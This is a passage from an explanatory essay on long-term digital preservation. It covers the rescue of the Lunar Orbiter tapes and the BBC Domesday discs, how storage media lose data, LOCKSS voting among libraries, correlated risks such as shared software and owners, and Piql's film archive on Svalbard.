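or more than nine-tenths of the G-Drive, provided that the G-Drive could deliver its files that quickly. Staff would have to start copying before they knew whether the storm would be severe, and most alarms would turn out to be false. If they already had an older backup, they would need to copy only the latest changes, which might take minutes.

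War and solar storms also threaten different places. Secret locations may protect Yandex's new zones from drones but not from a solar storm. The Emirates, only about 25 degrees from the equator, are much less exposed to geomagnetic storms than northern Virginia, which is far from Iran's drones. An archive with one copy in each place would be unlikely to lose both to the same war or storm.

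## Old tapes and discs that were hard to read

A long blackout or a bankruptcy can leave an archive's disks undamaged but switched off, with nobody to look after them. How much anyone could read years later depends on how each medium ages and whether a suitable machine, the right software and any decryption keys still exist. In two well-known recoveries, one team read NASA tapes about 40 years old, and several other teams rescued a British survey from discs only 16 years old. Most of the data had survived in both cases, but the equipment for reading them had nearly disappeared.

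### The Lunar Orbiter tapes

In 1966 and 1967 NASA sent five Lunar Orbiter spacecraft to photograph the Moon and find landing sites for astronauts. Each spacecraft developed its film on board, scanned it with a narrow beam of light and sent the result to Earth by radio. Technicians on the ground filmed the pictures from a television screen, which gave them quick but poor copies. They also recorded the radio signal on two-inch magnetic tape, but the public saw only the film copies.

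The tapes stayed in an archive in Maryland until 1987 and then went to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, according to the US National Archives' *Shooting the Moon* (2018). They survived largely because of Nancy Evans, a NASA archivist. When a clerk asked Evans what to do with them, she asked what he normally did with such things, and he replied, "We usually destroy them," according to the Los Angeles Times' *New light on the moon* (2009).

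Only the Ampex FR-900 tape drive could play the tapes. The military had bought a few dozen, which stood seven feet tall and cost at least $300,000 each. Evans searched government surplus lists until an air force base in Florida offered her three in the late 1980s, and she found a fourth on a salvage list. None of the four worked, and she kept them at home for about two decades while NASA turned down her requests for repair money.

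In 2007 the space entrepreneur Dennis Wingo and the former NASA employee Keith Cowing collected the drives in rented trucks. NASA's Ames Research Center lent them an abandoned McDonald's to work in. Ken Zin, an army veteran who repaired video equipment at Ames, got one drive running with parts from the others and from rusting rocket shells in a junkyard. The team also had to rebuild the demodulator, which turns the recorded radio signal into a picture signal. Much of the work relied on maintenance manuals that a retired Ampex engineer happened to have kept on microfilm.

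The team released its first image, of the Earth rising over the Moon, in November 2008. By the following March it had spent $250,000. The Los Angeles Times compared this with one NASA centre's estimate of $6 million for the whole collection, but the team had released only two images by then, so the comparison made the project look less expensive than it was. The project received a further grant of $600,000 within months and continued for years.

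The team finished the main round of reading the roughly 1,500 tapes in February 2014 with very little missing, though Wingo had thought they would be lucky to read half. *Dennis Wingo Status Friday afternoon, February 27th 2014* (Wingo, 2014) lists the losses as one medium-resolution image, 90% of one high-resolution image and pieces of at least three others. Most of these gaps dated from the original recording, when, for example, operators missed parts of pictures while changing tapes and one switched off the recorder on a manager's orders.

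Age and poor labelling still caused trouble. One brand of tape kept clogging the playback heads, which couldn't be replaced because nobody had made new ones since the 1970s. Some tapes had no sequence numbers, so Wingo had to play part of each one to find out what was on it.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the first recovered image had twice the resolution and four times the dynamic range (the span from darkest to brightest tone) of the version the public knew. Wingo and Byrne later found in *Analysis of Lunar Orbiter Images Recovered From Analog Tape* that the resolution had hardly changed and the gain was mainly in dynamic range. The tapes had kept the brightest and darkest tones that the old television tube cut off.

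These tapes were unusually lucky because they spent decades in protective storage and one determined person saved both the tapes and the drives. In the early 1980s, NASA probably erased and reused the original tapes of the Apollo moonwalk, according to WNYC Studios' *Preventing NASA dark age*. In 1990, the agency had 1.2 million reels from 260 missions that it had not thoroughly catalogued.

### The BBC Domesday discs

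In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, with a new survey of Britain. About a million people contributed, many of them schoolchildren. The survey included 25,000 maps and 50,000 pictures (The Observer, 2002). The BBC published it on two 12-inch videodiscs in a format called LV-ROM, which stored the pictures as analogue television frames and put the text and data in the channel normally used for sound.

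Reading the discs required a BBC Master microcomputer with several additions and a special Philips player. The package cost around £4,000, more than twice what the project had expected, as three of the later rescuers recall in Ariadne's *Domesday Redux*. Few schools could afford it. CD-ROM soon became the standard, and with so few LV-ROM players in use, companies had little reason to keep supporting them.

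By 2002 people were using the discs as a warning. The University of Michigan School of Information's *CAMiLEON project cracks twentieth-century ''Domesday book''* (2002) called them "essentially unreadable within a few years". This was an exaggeration, because Jeffrey Darlington of Britain's National Archives found that the system the archive had received in 1986 still worked, as did one in storage at the University of Brighton. But working systems were rare and fragile, and on most of them wear between the disc and the drive spindle made loading a disc a delicate job.

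The rescuers used two methods, emulation and migration. An emulator is a program that makes one computer behave like another, so that old software runs on it unchanged. CAMiLEON, a joint project of the universities of Leeds and Michigan, connected a surviving player to a modern computer and copied the text and data files. It then digitised the television frames, which took up about 70 gigabytes per side. The team adapted an existing emulator of the BBC microcomputer to imitate the extra processor and the disc player as well. When the 1986 software requested a picture from the player, the emulator supplied the stored copy. The team demonstrated the system in December 2002.

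Migration means converting the data into a form that current software can use. Adrian Pearce, a programmer whose wife had led one of the survey teams, did this for one of the two discs. He linked the old computer to a PC to copy the data, and some files took over 50 hours each. He had copied more than 300 megabytes when the strain destroyed the old computer's motherboard and he had to find another. He had no technical documentation, so he worked out the structure of the data by studying the raw bytes and thinking about how he would have designed it in 1986. The new Windows version took him 16 months.

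Andy Finney, who had produced the original discs, tracked down the source videotapes to get better copies of the pictures. The earliest set was in the loft of the project's former head. The CAMiLEON team preferred the slightly faulty images from the discs because it wanted to reproduce what users had seen in 1986. Ariadne compares the dispute to the question of whether pianists should play Bach, who wrote for the harpsichord. An archive can avoid the choice by keeping the original bits alongside the converted files, if it has enough storage space.

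Neither method is a permanent solution. Emulators need adapting to new computers, and converted files eventually need another conversion. Pearce's version appeared on the web in 2004 but went offline in 2008 after his sudden death. The BBC launched another web version in 2011 and closed it in 2018, though Britain's National Archives keeps a copy. The archive had also stored the restored pictures on Digital Betacam tape, which, according to Ariadne in 2003, was safe for perhaps ten more years. Sony has since stopped making the machines that play it. Volunteers at Domesday86 are now digitising the complete signal from the discs and developing a replacement for the Philips player.

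### How each medium loses its data

The flash memory in a solid-state drive (SSD) stores data as electrons trapped in cells behind a thin layer of insulating oxide. Each write forces electrons through the oxide and damages it slightly. Intel (2012) describes two ways a worn cell then loses charge. Some electrons lodge in the damaged oxide and later escape, much faster in heat. Others leak out through gaps in the oxide, at a rate that depends little on temperature. A drive in use moves its data often enough to renew the charge, but it can't do this without power.

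JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, requires a consumer SSD to keep its data for at least one year without power at 30 °C. A data-centre SSD must keep its data for at least three months at 40 °C. Both requirements apply to drives that have already reached their rated limit for writing. IBM cites the three-month figure when warning customers about shutting down flash storage for long periods. Drives with less wear keep their data much longer. Intel estimated that one consumer model in ordinary use would keep its data for between 3.5 years and more than 25 years at 30 °C.

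Engineers estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation:

A = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

A is the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises from T₁ to T₂, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant. For the escape of lodged electrons, E is about 1.1 electronvolts, so cooling a drive from 40 °C to 25 °C slows the process almost eightfold and would extend three months of retention to nearly two years. Cooling helps a worn drive much less than this, because charge also leaks through the oxide. E for that leak is only about 0.2 electronvolts, so the same cooling slows it by a factor of about 1.5. In one of Intel's data-centre drives at full wear, the leak alone limits retention to about seven months at 40 °C, or roughly ten months at 25 °C.

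Intel's figures are for older flash with two bits in each cell. Many newer drives store three or four, so a smaller loss of charge can change the value. Few public tests of such drives exist. Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered SSD endurance investigation finds severe data loss and performance issues* describes a very small one with cheap three-bit drives. After two years without power, a barely used drive was intact. A drive that the tester had first worn to more than four times its rated limit had four corrupt files, and checking its contents took 43 minutes instead of 10. Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered flash drive data retention test shows promising results after six years* reports that a blogger found no errors on five USB sticks. Neither test is large enough to give a failure rate, but both fit Intel's finding that wear matters a great deal.

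The magnetisation in a hard disk is far more durable. The average time before heat reverses one magnetic grain is roughly

τ = τ₀ × exp(E / kT)

where τ₀ is about a billionth of a second and E is now the energy needed to reverse the grain. Designers aim for an E of around 60 times kT, which gives a few billion years. At 40 times kT it would be less than eight years, so they have to be careful when they make the grains smaller. The mechanical parts usually fail much earlier. Lubricant can thicken or migrate, heads can stick to the platters, and helium can leak out of drives that are filled with it. Electronic parts age too. A specialist can sometimes move the platters into a matching drive, but that takes a clean room and a healthy drive of the same model.

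Magnetic tape is a plastic film coated with magnetic particles in a glue-like binder. Moisture in the air slowly breaks the binder's long molecules apart, and the coating becomes sticky or comes off on the playback head. Technicians can often bake a sticky tape at about 50 °C for several hours and then play it for a few weeks. Makers of LTO tape, the most common kind for data archives, generally quote a life of up to 30 years at 16 to 25 °C and 20 to 50% relative humidity.

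Recordable CDs and most recordable DVDs contain a layer of dye. The writing laser makes dark marks in the dye, and the player reads the disc by detecting them. Light, heat and moisture gradually fade the dye until the player can no longer distinguish the marks from the unmarked spots. Laboratories age discs at high temperatures and calculate an expected life at 25 °C and 50% humidity. Conservators estimate lifespans from about 10 years for poor DVDs to more than a century for the best CDs with a gold reflective layer. Factory-pressed discs, like those of the Domesday project, have no dye to fade, but their aluminium layer can corrode.

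Ordinary polyester-based preservation microfilm is rated to last about 500 years at up to 21 °C and 50% humidity, and some companies now make film and glass specially for digital archives. Acid-free paper should last for centuries. Cheap acidic paper can turn brittle within decades, but people can still read it.

The table gives rough estimates, based on these figures, for media kept in a dry room at 20 to 25 °C with no power or maintenance. The estimates cover only the data on the medium. Reading the tapes and optical discs would still require a working machine.

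| Medium | One month | One year | Ten years | A century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, heavily worn | Very likely | Uncertain | Unlikely | No |
| SSD, lightly used | Very likely | Very likely | Uncertain | No |
| Hard disk | Very likely | Very likely | Many, but some will not start | Perhaps the platters, hardly any working drives |
| LTO tape | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Unlikely |
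| Recordable CD or DVD | Very likely | Very likely | Most good discs | Only the best |
| Polyester microfilm | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Acid-free paper | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |

Heat would change several rows. A server room without cooling in a hot climate could stay at 40 °C for months, which is bad for flash memory, and a damp basement would be worse for tape and optical discs.

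### Losing the reader, the format or the key

As with the Lunar Orbiter tapes, the drives for modern tape go out of production long before the tapes wear out. LTO drives have typically read their own generation of tape and one or two earlier ones. Tenth-generation drives, which arrived in 2025, can't read any earlier tapes. An archive that keeps a tape for 30 years therefore has to keep an old drive working or copy the data to newer tapes several times.

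A shortage of drives can also make a rescue extremely slow. Suppose an archive has 100,000 tapes of 18 terabytes each and only ten working drives, which read 400 megabytes per second. Reading everything once would take

100,000 × 18 × 10¹² bytes / (10 × 400 × 10⁶ bytes/s) = 450,000,000 s ≈ 14 years

even if no drive ever stopped. The staff would have to choose what to read first, so they would need a catalogue they could open without the tapes.

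An unknown format is usually a smaller obstacle. Pearce could decode the Domesday data because it contained regular patterns and he could compare his results with a working original. Some archivists have proposed making decoding easier with a Universal Virtual Computer, an imaginary machine with a very simple design. Archives would store decoding programs written for it, and future programmers would only have to build an emulator of that one machine from its written description.

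Encryption removes the patterns that Pearce relied on. Large cloud services commonly encrypt each file with its own key and then encrypt that key with a master key. The disk holds the encrypted file and its encrypted key, but the master key is kept in a separate, tamper-resistant device, often in another building. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need around 10⁵¹ years on average to guess a missing one.

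Cloud companies use this to destroy a customer's data quickly, by deleting the master key and leaving the disks alone. The same thing could happen by accident if a company went bankrupt or the devices storing its keys failed. Some of these devices hold keys in memory that depends on a small battery, so a long shutdown could erase the keys even if the hard disks were undamaged.

Private files are exposed to this as well. Many new Windows laptops encrypt their drives automatically and store a recovery key in the owner's Microsoft account. The laptop normally unlocks the drive by itself, using a key protected by a chip on the motherboard. If the motherboard fails, the owner needs the recovery key to read the drive on another computer, and that key may exist only on a distant server.

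An archive can guard against losing an encryption key at little cost by printing it on paper, since a 256-bit key fits on one sheet as 64 letters and digits. Anyone who steals the sheet can read the files, so the archive may prefer to split the key mathematically among five people so that any three can rebuild it but two together learn nothing about it. The archive also has to keep its decryption software and a list of which key opens which file.

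### The case against the term "digital dark age"

Some specialists, including the computing historian David Anderson and Jon Tilbury of the preservation software company Preservica, object to talk of a digital dark age. They argue that preservation practice has improved and that common formats have stayed readable. They have good evidence on formats, since JPEG dates from 1992 and PDF from 1993, and ordinary software still opens files from those years. Rosenthal made much the same point in 2011 about the formats of 1995.

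The Domesday discs are weak evidence against this view, because hardly anyone used LV-ROM. A format with hundreds of millions of users gives programmers a strong reason to keep supporting it, and it leaves behind many copies of the software that reads it. Adobe Flash is a harder case for this view, because it once ran animations and games on a large share of websites, yet Adobe ended support in 2020 and browsers dropped it. By then volunteers were already developing an emulator called Ruffle, which now runs many of the old files.

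Archivists are also much better organised than they were in 1986. Britain's National Archives has run PRONOM, a public register of file formats, since 2002. An international standard for how a digital archive should work was published in 2003, and PDF/A, a version of PDF that includes its own fonts and forbids encryption, followed in 2005. Many archives now check their files against stored checksums and convert them before a format falls out of use. Tilbury's company sells software for this work, so it has an interest in showing that the work succeeds, but plenty of archives with no such interest use the same methods.

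### If maintenance stops

The argument about formats still applies fairly well in a disaster. Formats become obsolete because people move on to new software, and few would do so during a long blackout. Millions of laptops would still hold programs that open a PDF or a JPEG. Someone who got one of those laptops running ten years later could probably read any ordinary, unencrypted file on a disk that still worked.

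The argument about better practice is much weaker, because good practice consists largely of work that people have to keep doing. Checksums reveal damage only if someone runs the program that compares them, and a plan to replace hard disks every five years doesn't help if the disks have been left on a shelf for fifteen. A modern archive may even survive neglect less well than the Maryland warehouse did, if it keeps its only copies on heavily used SSDs and its encryption keys with a cloud company.

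Even so, the time scale is reassuring for a solar storm. The gloomiest forecasts are for a blackout of about two years, and over that period the table shows a serious risk only for worn flash. Large-scale permanent loss would require a longer breakdown in which people also lost the means to make repairs. Wingo's team could buy spare parts on eBay, and a company in Colorado still refurbished the playback heads. Finney could take the Domesday videotapes to a BBC laboratory that still had a machine to play them. Rescuers in a much poorer world would not have such suppliers and laboratories.

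Staff returning to an archive after several years without power should copy the worn SSDs first, while they still hold some charge, and then the hard disks, starting with those that hold the only copy of something. Tapes in a dry room can usually wait if someone maintains the tape drives.

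## LOCKSS and the case for many independent copies

The rescuers of the Lunar Orbiter tapes and the Domesday discs were lucky that anything had survived. Libraries have traditionally relied on having many copies instead. If hundreds of them buy the same journal, a fire in one does little harm to the record. This protection weakened in the 1990s, when academic journals moved to the web. Libraries stopped buying copies and began paying for access to the publisher's copy, so decades of issues could be lost if the publisher closed.

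David Rosenthal, then at Sun Microsystems, and Victoria Reich of Stanford University Libraries designed LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") to restore the old arrangement. Their paper *Permanent Web Publishing* describes a prototype with far more copies than it needed to survive the failures they expected, so no central office had to keep track of them all. About 50 libraries around the world began testing the system in 1999.

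### How the libraries check their copies

Each library runs an ordinary computer that downloads new issues of the journals the library subscribes to. When a reader follows a link, the computer supplies the publisher's version if it is still online and the library's copy if it is not.

The hard part is knowing whether the library's copy is still good. Publishers did not sign their files or list what belonged to each issue, and downloads sometimes went wrong, so a library had no trusted checksum to compare with. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, rely on agreement among many libraries instead. Their software treats a year's run of a journal as one unit and regularly holds a poll on it:

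1. A library's computer picks a random sample of other computers that hold the same unit and invites them to vote.
2. Each computer that accepts sends back a random number. The caller has to complete a long calculation with this number and return the proof.
3. Each voter also names a few other computers that hold the unit. The caller invites some of them, but their votes do not count this time. A newcomer that votes correctly becomes eligible for later polls.
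4. Each voter computes a checksum from the random number and its own copy of the unit. Because the number is new each time, a computer that has lost the file cannot reuse an old answer.
5. The caller repeats the calculation on its own copy and counts how many votes agree.

The result depends on the number of valid votes, V, and the largest minority allowed, D. If at least V − D votes agree with the caller, its copy is good. If D or fewer agree, its copy is damaged. Any number in between triggers an alarm.

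Suppose V is 10 and D is 3. If seven or more votes agree with its copy, the computer does nothing until the next poll. If three or fewer agree, it fetches a new copy from one of the voters that disagreed and counts again. If four, five or six agree, it makes no change and alerts the staff, who contact the other libraries and compare the copies. Random damage affects few copies at a time, so an even split suggests an attack.

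In a later version, described in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, each library typically holds a poll on each unit every three months. The software compares the copies block by block, so it can replace a damaged block without fetching the whole unit.

A library sends a repair only to a computer that proved in an earlier poll that it held the same material, so nobody can use the system to obtain journals they never had. This reassured publishers, whose permission the libraries needed under American copyright law.

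### What the simulations found

An attacker might try to change an article in every library at once, for example to suppress an embarrassing result. Maniatis and colleagues made this slow and computationally demanding. Every invitation and vote takes computing time, so running thousands of false voters takes a great deal of it. More computers do not help an attacker much, because a library replaces its copy only after a poll that it called itself. After each poll, the library's computer also drops some voters from its list and adds a few "friends", institutions that the staff know. This makes it harder for false voters to fill the list by nominating one another.

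The team simulated attempts to corrupt a document, to discredit the system with false alarms and to slow it down. In the worst case for readers, a software flaw gave the attacker immediate control of a third of the computers. Over decades of sustained effort, the attacker then raised a reader's chance of seeing a damaged copy by at most another 3.5 percentage points. The system was also likely to raise an alarm before the damage became irreversible.

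The result depends on the simulated libraries using several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw could not affect them all. In practice, nearly all LOCKSS libraries run the software that the Stanford team maintains, and a serious flaw in it could expose far more than a third of them.

A LOCKSS computer was cheap even in 2003. A PC with three 180-gigabyte disks cost less than $1,000 and could hold about 210 years' worth of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, the largest journal the team had found, at under $5 for each year. A computer checking 210 units every three months had about five hours for each poll, enough to question some 17 other libraries.

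### LOCKSS and CLOCKSS today

Libraries now use LOCKSS for government documents, theses and local collections as well as journals, often in private networks of a few institutions. The largest related archive is CLOCKSS, which publishers and libraries run together. CLOCKSS keeps copies at twelve institutions in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, and by the mid-2020s it held tens of millions of journal articles. Readers can't access the copies while a publisher still offers the material, but if a journal disappears from the web, CLOCKSS makes it free to everyone.

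Many publishers, especially small ones, don't belong to any such scheme. In 2024 Martin Eve of Birkbeck, University of London, checked more than 7 million scholarly works and could not find about 28% of them in any major archive.

### Why four copies can be little safer than two

Suppose that each copy of a file has a 5% chance of loss over some period, and that the losses are independent. The chance of losing all four copies is

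0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

or about 6 in a million. Now add a 1% chance of a single event that destroys all of them. If p is each copy's own chance of loss, n the number of copies and c the chance of the shared event, the chance of losing everything is

P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00000625 ≈ 0.010006

This is about 1%, or 1,600 times the risk without the shared event. Additional copies barely help because they reduce pⁿ but not c, so the risk can't fall below 1% however many copies there are. Doubling the number from two to four lowers the risk by only a fifth, from 1.25% to about 1%.

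Dividing the copies among different risks works much better. In the table, each copy still has its own 5% chance of loss and is also exposed to an event with a 1% chance of happening. Only the number of copies exposed to the same event changes.

| Arrangement of four copies | Chance of losing all four |
|---|---|
| One event can destroy all four | 10,006 in a million |
| Two pairs, each exposed to a separate event | 156 in a million |
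| Each copy exposed to a separate event | 13 in a million |

Moving two of the four copies out of reach of the shared event therefore cuts the risk by a factor of 64, without any new disks.

Copies can share more than one weakness. If five separate events each have a 1% chance of destroying all the copies, the combined chance is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

An archive that removes only one of them, say by moving a copy to another city, still has a risk of 3.9%. This is why copies should differ in location, power grid, software, owner and source of funding. Distance protects against a fire but not against a bad update that reaches every site on the same night. Different software doesn't help if one company owns all the copies and goes bankrupt, and separate owners may still depend on the same grant. Disks from one production batch can share a defect, so an archive should also avoid buying all its disks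 together.

These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has good statistics for rare events that destroy several archives. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2005), Baker, Shah and colleagues argue that a realistic estimate must include human and organisational failures as well as broken disks. Their model also allows for one fault causing others.

Sales figures for storage systems usually rest on much simpler assumptions. The Digital Preservation Coalition gives the example of a disk array with a claimed average of 1,000 years before it loses data, and warns archivists to treat such numbers with great care. A typical claim of this kind is useless for preservation, according to Rosenthal, in *Bit Preservation*. Nobody can test one directly. Suppose that an archive wants an even chance of keeping a petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, for a century without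 a single error. If bits fail independently, each must have a half-life of

8 × 10¹⁵ × 100 years = 8 × 10¹⁷ years

which is nearly 60 million times the age of the universe. Engineers can only calculate such reliability from a model, and if the model leaves out shared causes, the answer can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Shared software: the PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that an attacker could use to take full control of a server. The security company Wiz found at least one of the flaws in every PHP version of the past decade, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026).

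Governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day, Scribner reports in *Black October* (2026). Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that limited access, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Wikimedia shut down supporting services until it could patch them, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). The foundation marked its emergency maintenance complete at 00:30 UTC, EconoTimes reports in *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

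TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists both Wikipedia and the Internet Archive. The same programming language caused trouble for both in the same week, even though they have different owners, buildings and donors. Someone choosing homes for two copies of a document might reasonably have considered them independent.

The harm was much smaller than many people had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Irei later asked whether the security industry had overreacted. For an archive, though, closing a website for a day does much less harm than an intruder who can delete files could do.

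An archive's public website should not be able to change or delete the stored copies, and at least one copy should be offline or run on different software. Software flaws become more dangerous when nobody maintains the software. PHP's developers no longer update version 8.1 or earlier, so staff who restart an old server after a long blackout should update its software before connecting it to the internet.

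Shared software can also spread damage from one collection to another. In March 2026, a malicious script on Russian Wikipedia altered a file that other wikis used and then copied itself from user to user. It vandalised pages on several wikis, according to SC Media's *Wikimedia Foundation hit by JavaScript worm; editing restricted*. Wikis store earlier versions of each page, so editors can undo vandalism.

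### A shared owner: Nine PBS

In March 2026, Nine PBS, a public television station in St Louis, lost access to roughly 50 terabytes of programmes, photographs and other material covering about 70 years. Its storage provider, Open Source Storage, stopped answering messages, then cut off access on the day the contract expired. The contract gave the station 30 more days to collect its data, but by then the company's website was gone.

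The company's machines were in Iron Mountain's Denver data centre, which was still operating normally, but this did not help. According to TechRadar's *Public TV channel sues Iron Mountain data center* (2026), Iron Mountain said it only rented out the space and had no access to the data. Handing over a tenant's machines would have breached its contracts and could have exposed other customers' files.

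The station won a judgment in St Louis against the defunct company, but the company had nobody left to obey it, so the station sued again in Denver. A court filing lists more than 11,000 files, and the station's lawsuit described most of the material as "unique and irreplaceable", according to The Denver Post's *70 years of St. Louis history is stuck*. The judge ruled that the station owned the material and ordered Iron Mountain to cooperate. Nine PBS had to pay the overdue storage fees and had 30 days to find someone, possibly a former employee of the provider, who could retrieve its files without touching anyone else's. By mid-August it still did not have its archive back.

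The data apparently still existed, but the disks could have failed during the legal dispute. Four copies in four cities could all have become unreachable on the same day if they were with the same provider. Three 20-terabyte disks in the station's own building would have held all the data.

### The Internet Archive and offline Wikipedia

Many web pages survive in only one place. For example, WBUR (2025) used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to find a 2021 statement that was no longer on Congresswoman Elise Stefanik's website.

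The Internet Archive reported 99 petabytes of unique data and 212 petabytes of total storage for December 2021, or about two copies of an average item. It has long kept most of these copies in the San Francisco Bay Area, where one earthquake could damage several of its buildings. Partial copies exist elsewhere, including one of the early web at the Library of Alexandria in Egypt. A full copy of the 2021 collection on another continent would need about 5,000 20-terabyte disks, plus machines, electricity and staff.

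Lawsuits threaten all the copies that one organisation controls. In 2024 the Internet Archive lost an appeal against book publishers. It withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending, but the case did not force it to destroy its scans. In another case, settled in 2025, record companies sought hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, which could have bankrupted the Archive. A second copy would be safer with a separate organisation in another country.

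Copyright makes such copies hard to arrange. The American exception for libraries allows at most three copies of a published work, and only under certain conditions, such as when the original is damaged and the library cannot buy another at a fair price. An archive that wants twelve copies usually needs the copyright owner's permission, which is why CLOCKSS signs contracts with publishers.

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and share its text. Kiwix, a Swiss non-profit, packages it for offline use. The full English version with pictures takes up a little over 100 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory card, and a free program opens it on a phone or laptop. Kiwix files leave out the articles' edit histories, and a downloaded copy does not include later changes to Wikipedia.

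Nobody looks after most of these copies, and many must get lost or deleted. Large numbers make up for this. If each copy has only an even chance of surviving, then 18 independent copies are still slightly safer than the four careful ones in the first calculation:

0.5¹⁸ ≈ 0.0000038

People around the world have downloaded far more than 18 copies of Wikipedia through Kiwix. These copies differ in location, owner, power supply and funding, although they share a file format and any errors in the edition. Two people with the same edition can repair each other's damaged files, because the files should be identical. Kiwix therefore protects Wikipedia very well, but thousands of volunteers will not store a small archive's unique photographs.

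### Live copies in a continental blackout

If a solar storm blacked out North America, the CLOCKSS copies in Europe, Asia and Australia would remain intact and could keep holding polls. Readers there could still use any journals that CLOCKSS had already opened. Readers in North America could not reach these copies without power and a working connection. However, someone with a solar charger and a Kiwix file on a phone could still look up how to purify water.

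LOCKSS suits long interruptions because nothing in it has to happen quickly. In the 2003 design, a computer that receives too few votes from other libraries makes no decision about its copy and tries again. It does not treat libraries that fail to respond as having lost their files. If they still don't respond, the computer alerts its library's staff.

Inside the blackout, damage would build up without anyone repairing it. Suppose that an archive has four copies, each with a 5% chance of damage per year, and normally repairs them every three months. It loses a file only if all four copies suffer damage within the same three months. Over two years, or eight such periods, the chance is about

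8 × 0.0125⁴ ≈ 0.0000002

or 1 in 5 million. If all four copies are in the blackout and nobody can check them for the whole two years, the chance becomes

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, about 500 times higher. This is still a small risk for any one file, but in a collection of 10 million files it would mean losing about a thousand. The estimate also assumes that the disks age no faster in an unheated or flooded building. If two of the copies were on a continent that still had power, their owners could go on repairing them, and the expected loss would be far smaller.

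When the power returned, a library would also have to rejoin the network. The other computers would have removed the library's computer from their lists after it missed enough polls, and many addresses on its own list might no longer work. The 2003 design has the computer start again from its list of friends, so the staff should keep that list on paper, with telephone numbers.

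## The Svalbard vaults and digital data on film and glass

Every copy in a network like LOCKSS needs electricity, new disks and someone to look after it. An alternative is to write the data once on a material that lasts for centuries and then leave it alone. The best-known attempt is in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole.

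### What the mine holds

The Arctic World Archive opened in 2017 in Mine 3, a coal mine near Longyearbyen that had stopped production in 1996. It is a joint venture between the state-owned mining company Store Norske and Piql, a Norwegian firm that records digital data on photographic film. Norway, Brazil and Mexico made the first deposits. Sabliński and Trujillo, who both work for Piql, write in *Piql. Long-term preservation technology study* (2021) that by 2021 the archive held data from 16 countries, including manuscripts from the Vatican Library. Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* (2026) reports that more than 25 organisations, including UNESCO, took part in the largest deposit so far, on 28 February 2026.

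Each depositor decides what to send, so the collection is uneven. Arctic World Archive's *Deposited data in 2026* (2026) lists a treaty on plant genetic resources and a dance film from the town of Kristiansund. A historian who had only the records in the mine would know little about most of the world beyond a few well-documented institutions.

The best-documented deposit came from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share source code. On 2 February 2020 it copied every active public project. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, a project qualified if it had changed since 13 November 2019, had at least one star (a user's mark of interest) and a change within the past year, or had at least 250 stars. GitHub took only the current version of each project, without its history. It also left out binary files (such as images and compiled programs) larger than 100 kilobytes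 from projects with fewer than 250 stars.

Piql wrote the resulting 21 terabytes to 186 reels of film. The reels flew to Svalbard in the hold of a passenger plane and went into the mine on 8 July 2020, according to GitHub (2020). Two years later, GitHub added a 1,400-kilogram steel vault to hold them, which it described in *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed* (2022). It also added the text of Wikipedia in five languages and the "Tech Tree", a collection of works on computers and the technologies behind them, bringing the total to 188 reels.

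### How a file becomes dots on film

Piql uses 35-millimetre black-and-white film, like cinema film, with a polyester base and a layer of gelatine that contains light-sensitive silver compounds. Its software cuts the files into pieces and turns each piece into a picture that resembles a very dense QR code. A chip with 8.8 million tiny mirrors projects each picture onto one frame of film, and each mirror makes a dot 6 micrometres across. Developing chemicals then turn the exposed spots into metallic silver, which makes the picture permanent.

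Each dot has one of four shades of grey, as Piql's *Behind Our Services* explains, so it stores two bits. A frame can therefore hold at most

4,096 × 2,160 dots × 2 bits / 8 ≈ 2.2 million bytes

A reel holds 120 gigabytes in about 65,000 frames. The machine writes 20 frames per second and fills a reel in under an hour. Piql then scans the whole reel, rebuilds the files and compares their checksums with those of the originals, which confirms that the film was readable at least once.

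Film takes up a lot of room. GitHub's 21 terabytes would almost fit on one 20-terabyte hard disk, but on film they fill 186 reels of 950 metres each, or 177 kilometres in total.

### How the code copes with scratches

A scratch one millimetre wide covers about 170 dots in every row it crosses. Piql protects the data with Reed–Solomon codes, which also allow a scratched CD to play.

Suppose, for example, that the data are the numbers 3 and 5. A program can treat them as the line y = 3 + 5x and store the height of the line at five places: 8, 13, 18, 23 and 28. Any two of these heights are enough to redraw the line and recover the 3 and the 5, so the film could lose the other three. If one height is wrong and nobody knows which, a program can find it because the other four still lie on a single line. Real codes use curves instead of lines. In general, k numbers stored as n symbols can be recovered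 after n − k losses in known places, or half as many errors in unknown places.

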